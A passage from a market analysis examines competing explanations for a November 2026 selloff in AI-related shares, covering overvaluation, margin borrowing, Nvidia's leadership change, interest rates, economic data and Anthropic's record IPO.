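Microsoft's tighter oversight of projects from Nebius, IREN and Nscale is similarly ambiguous. Microsoft had just said that demand exceeded its supply and that outside suppliers had delivered late, so it most likely tightened oversight to get the capacity on time. This is still bad news for the suppliers' lenders, because a tenant that monitors deadlines closely is more likely to act on a missed one.

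### Overpriced shares and borrowed positions

If prices had simply risen too far, the shares that had gained the most should have fallen the most. The memory-chip company SanDisk fits this pattern well. Laidley reports that after November 5 its shares had lost half their value in a month but were still up more than 250 percent for the year. A month earlier, they must have been worth about seven times their January price. David Sekera, Morningstar's chief US market strategist, said hardware companies that had profited from temporary shortages "ran too far, too fast" and had further to fall.

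CoreWeave and Nvidia fit this pattern less well. CoreWeave fell almost 10 percent on November 5, although its shares were close to their March 2025 offer price. Nvidia had gained only about 7 percent in 2026 before that day, and its fall more than erased that gain. Both had been higher in October, but neither had risen nearly as much as SanDisk since January.

The overvaluation explanation overlaps with the revenue gap because a share price is too high only relative to the profits investors can expect. But even if AI revenue covered the full cost of the data centers, SanDisk could still be overpriced if buyers had assumed that a shortage of memory chips would last forever.

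Borrowing can turn a modest fall in share prices into a large one. Suppose an investor buys $100 of shares with $50 of savings and a $50 loan, and the lender requires the investor's own stake to be at least 40 percent. If the shares fall to $80, the stake is $30, or 37.5 percent. The investor has to add money or sell at least $5 of shares, whatever the outlook for AI. If many investors are in the same position, their sales lower the price again and force more sales.

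Forced selling should affect unrelated investments too, because people who need cash sell whatever they can. Bitcoin fell about 5 percent on November 5, and the VIX, a measure of how much investors expect the S&P 500 to move, rose by more than 65 percent. But gold rose almost 1 percent and government bonds gained. Shares in AppLovin, an advertising technology company, jumped 31 percent after good results, so investors were still distinguishing between companies. Adam Turnquist, a strategist at LPL Financial, said volatility had not reached the extremes seen in the panic that often ends a selloff.

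Investors' use of borrowed money probably made the fall worse, particularly in shares they had bid up for months. The size of this effect is uncertain because prices don't show which sales were forced.

### The second wave

The S&P 500 fell on all seven trading days from November 12 to November 20. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 after a personal scandal that had also raised national-security questions. Nvidia's shares opened more than 14 percent lower and then recovered about half of that, according to *It’s a Really, Really Bad Day for Nvidia* (Tangermann, 2026). By the close on November 17, they had lost 17 percent since the start of the previous week.

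Huang's departure had nothing to do with AI revenue or the election. It could still lower the market directly because Nvidia is one of the largest companies in the major indexes, and the industry also lost its best-known advocate at a bad time. But his departure can't account for most of the second wave, because the broad index lost far more in the following week than on the day he left.

Nvidia's results were a fairly clean test of whether investors were worried about chip demand. The company reported earnings above analysts' expectations after the market closed on November 17. The Nasdaq Composite rose 0.4 percent the next day, but the S&P 500 slipped 0.2 percent, and on November 19 both fell by at least 2 percent. Strong chip sales did not reassure investors for long. We would expect this if investors doubted the chips would pay for themselves, since Nvidia makes money on the chips before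 its customers do, but it is equally consistent with worries about interest rates or the wider economy.

By November 16, traders were almost certain that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates in December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026). The ten-year yield had risen to 5.12 percent, from 4.84 percent on November 5. If investors previously discounted future profits at 8 percent a year, a rise of that size cuts the present value of a profit due in 20 years by about 5 percent, and of one due next year by only about 0.3 percent. The rise should therefore hurt companies whose expected profits are far in the future most, including many AI companies.

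But the S&P 500 rose 0.9 percent from November 5 to November 16, as the yield also rose. On November 17, shares fell even though the yield edged down. Higher rates may have left investors more nervous and borrowers weaker, but the daily moves don't suggest that rates set off the second wave.

The selloff also spread beyond technology during the week. On November 16 technology shares lost 3 percent while utilities and makers of everyday goods rose slightly, which looks like a problem specific to technology. The next day, all 11 sectors of the S&P 500 fell. By the close on November 19 the Dow had lost 6.2 percent for the week and the Nasdaq Composite 5 percent, according to ABC News. On November 5, by contrast, the Nasdaq had fallen much more than the Dow.

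Bad economic news helps explain the wider losses. A New York manufacturing index dropped from 25.5 to 7.8, a measure of homebuilders' confidence reached its lowest level since 2012, and Home Depot gave a disappointing outlook. Worries about AI may still have caused some of the wider fall. The Associated Press reports that bank shares dropped on November 17 because investors worried about how much a cut in AI spending would hurt the US economy.

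Software companies led the losses that day, with Salesforce down 9.5 percent and ServiceNow down 6.5 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall for 4th straight day as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). The simplest version of the revenue-gap explanation does not easily account for this. Many investors had sold software shares earlier in the year because they expected AI to replace some of these companies' products. If they now thought AI would struggle to find paying customers, software companies should have looked safer. A weaker economy or higher interest rates would explain the fall more easily.

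The Nasdaq then fell much further than the S&P 500 on November 20, so technology again led the losses. Judging by the daily moves, the second wave began with AI shares, spread to the rest of the market as economic worries grew, and ended with another selloff in technology. Doubts about AI revenue are a more plausible explanation for the beginning and end of the wave than for the middle.

### Anthropic's debut and the supply of new shares

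When a company sells many new shares, investors may sell other shares to pay for them. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, after SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's total was $93.5 billion including another 15 percent of shares. Employees could also sell a tenth of their holdings on the first day, according to Dina's *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026).

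Shares fell for several days before Anthropic's sale, as they should have if investors were raising cash to buy its shares. But the pressure should have eased once buyers had paid, and instead the S&P 500 lost 3.7 percent on the day after Anthropic's debut. US shares also lost a little over $6 trillion in the week to November 20, about 65 times what the sale raised. Even if every dollar of new shares had taken $10 off the value of other companies, the sale would explain less than a sixth of that loss.

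Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, 34 percent above the $83 offer price, and closed just above $97, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Investors who bought in the offering were up 17 percent by the close, while those who bought at the opening price were down about 13 percent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, but he has an interest in saying so because OpenAI plans to go public in 2027.

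At the closing price, Anthropic was worth at least $1.7 trillion, or about 21 times its October run-rate revenue. Investors would hardly have paid that if they had stopped believing AI could attract customers. But companies that sell chips or computing, which have other reasons to invest, had agreed to buy more than a quarter of the shares. Companies also often price new shares low enough to produce a gain on the first day.

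Investors may have welcomed Anthropic on a day when other AI shares were falling because they expect AI revenue to grow quickly but think the labs will keep more of it and data-center owners less. If the industry has built too much capacity, computing will get cheaper, which would hurt CoreWeave and could help labs that rent their computers. Anthropic would benefit only in part, because it has already signed long contracts for much of its computing.
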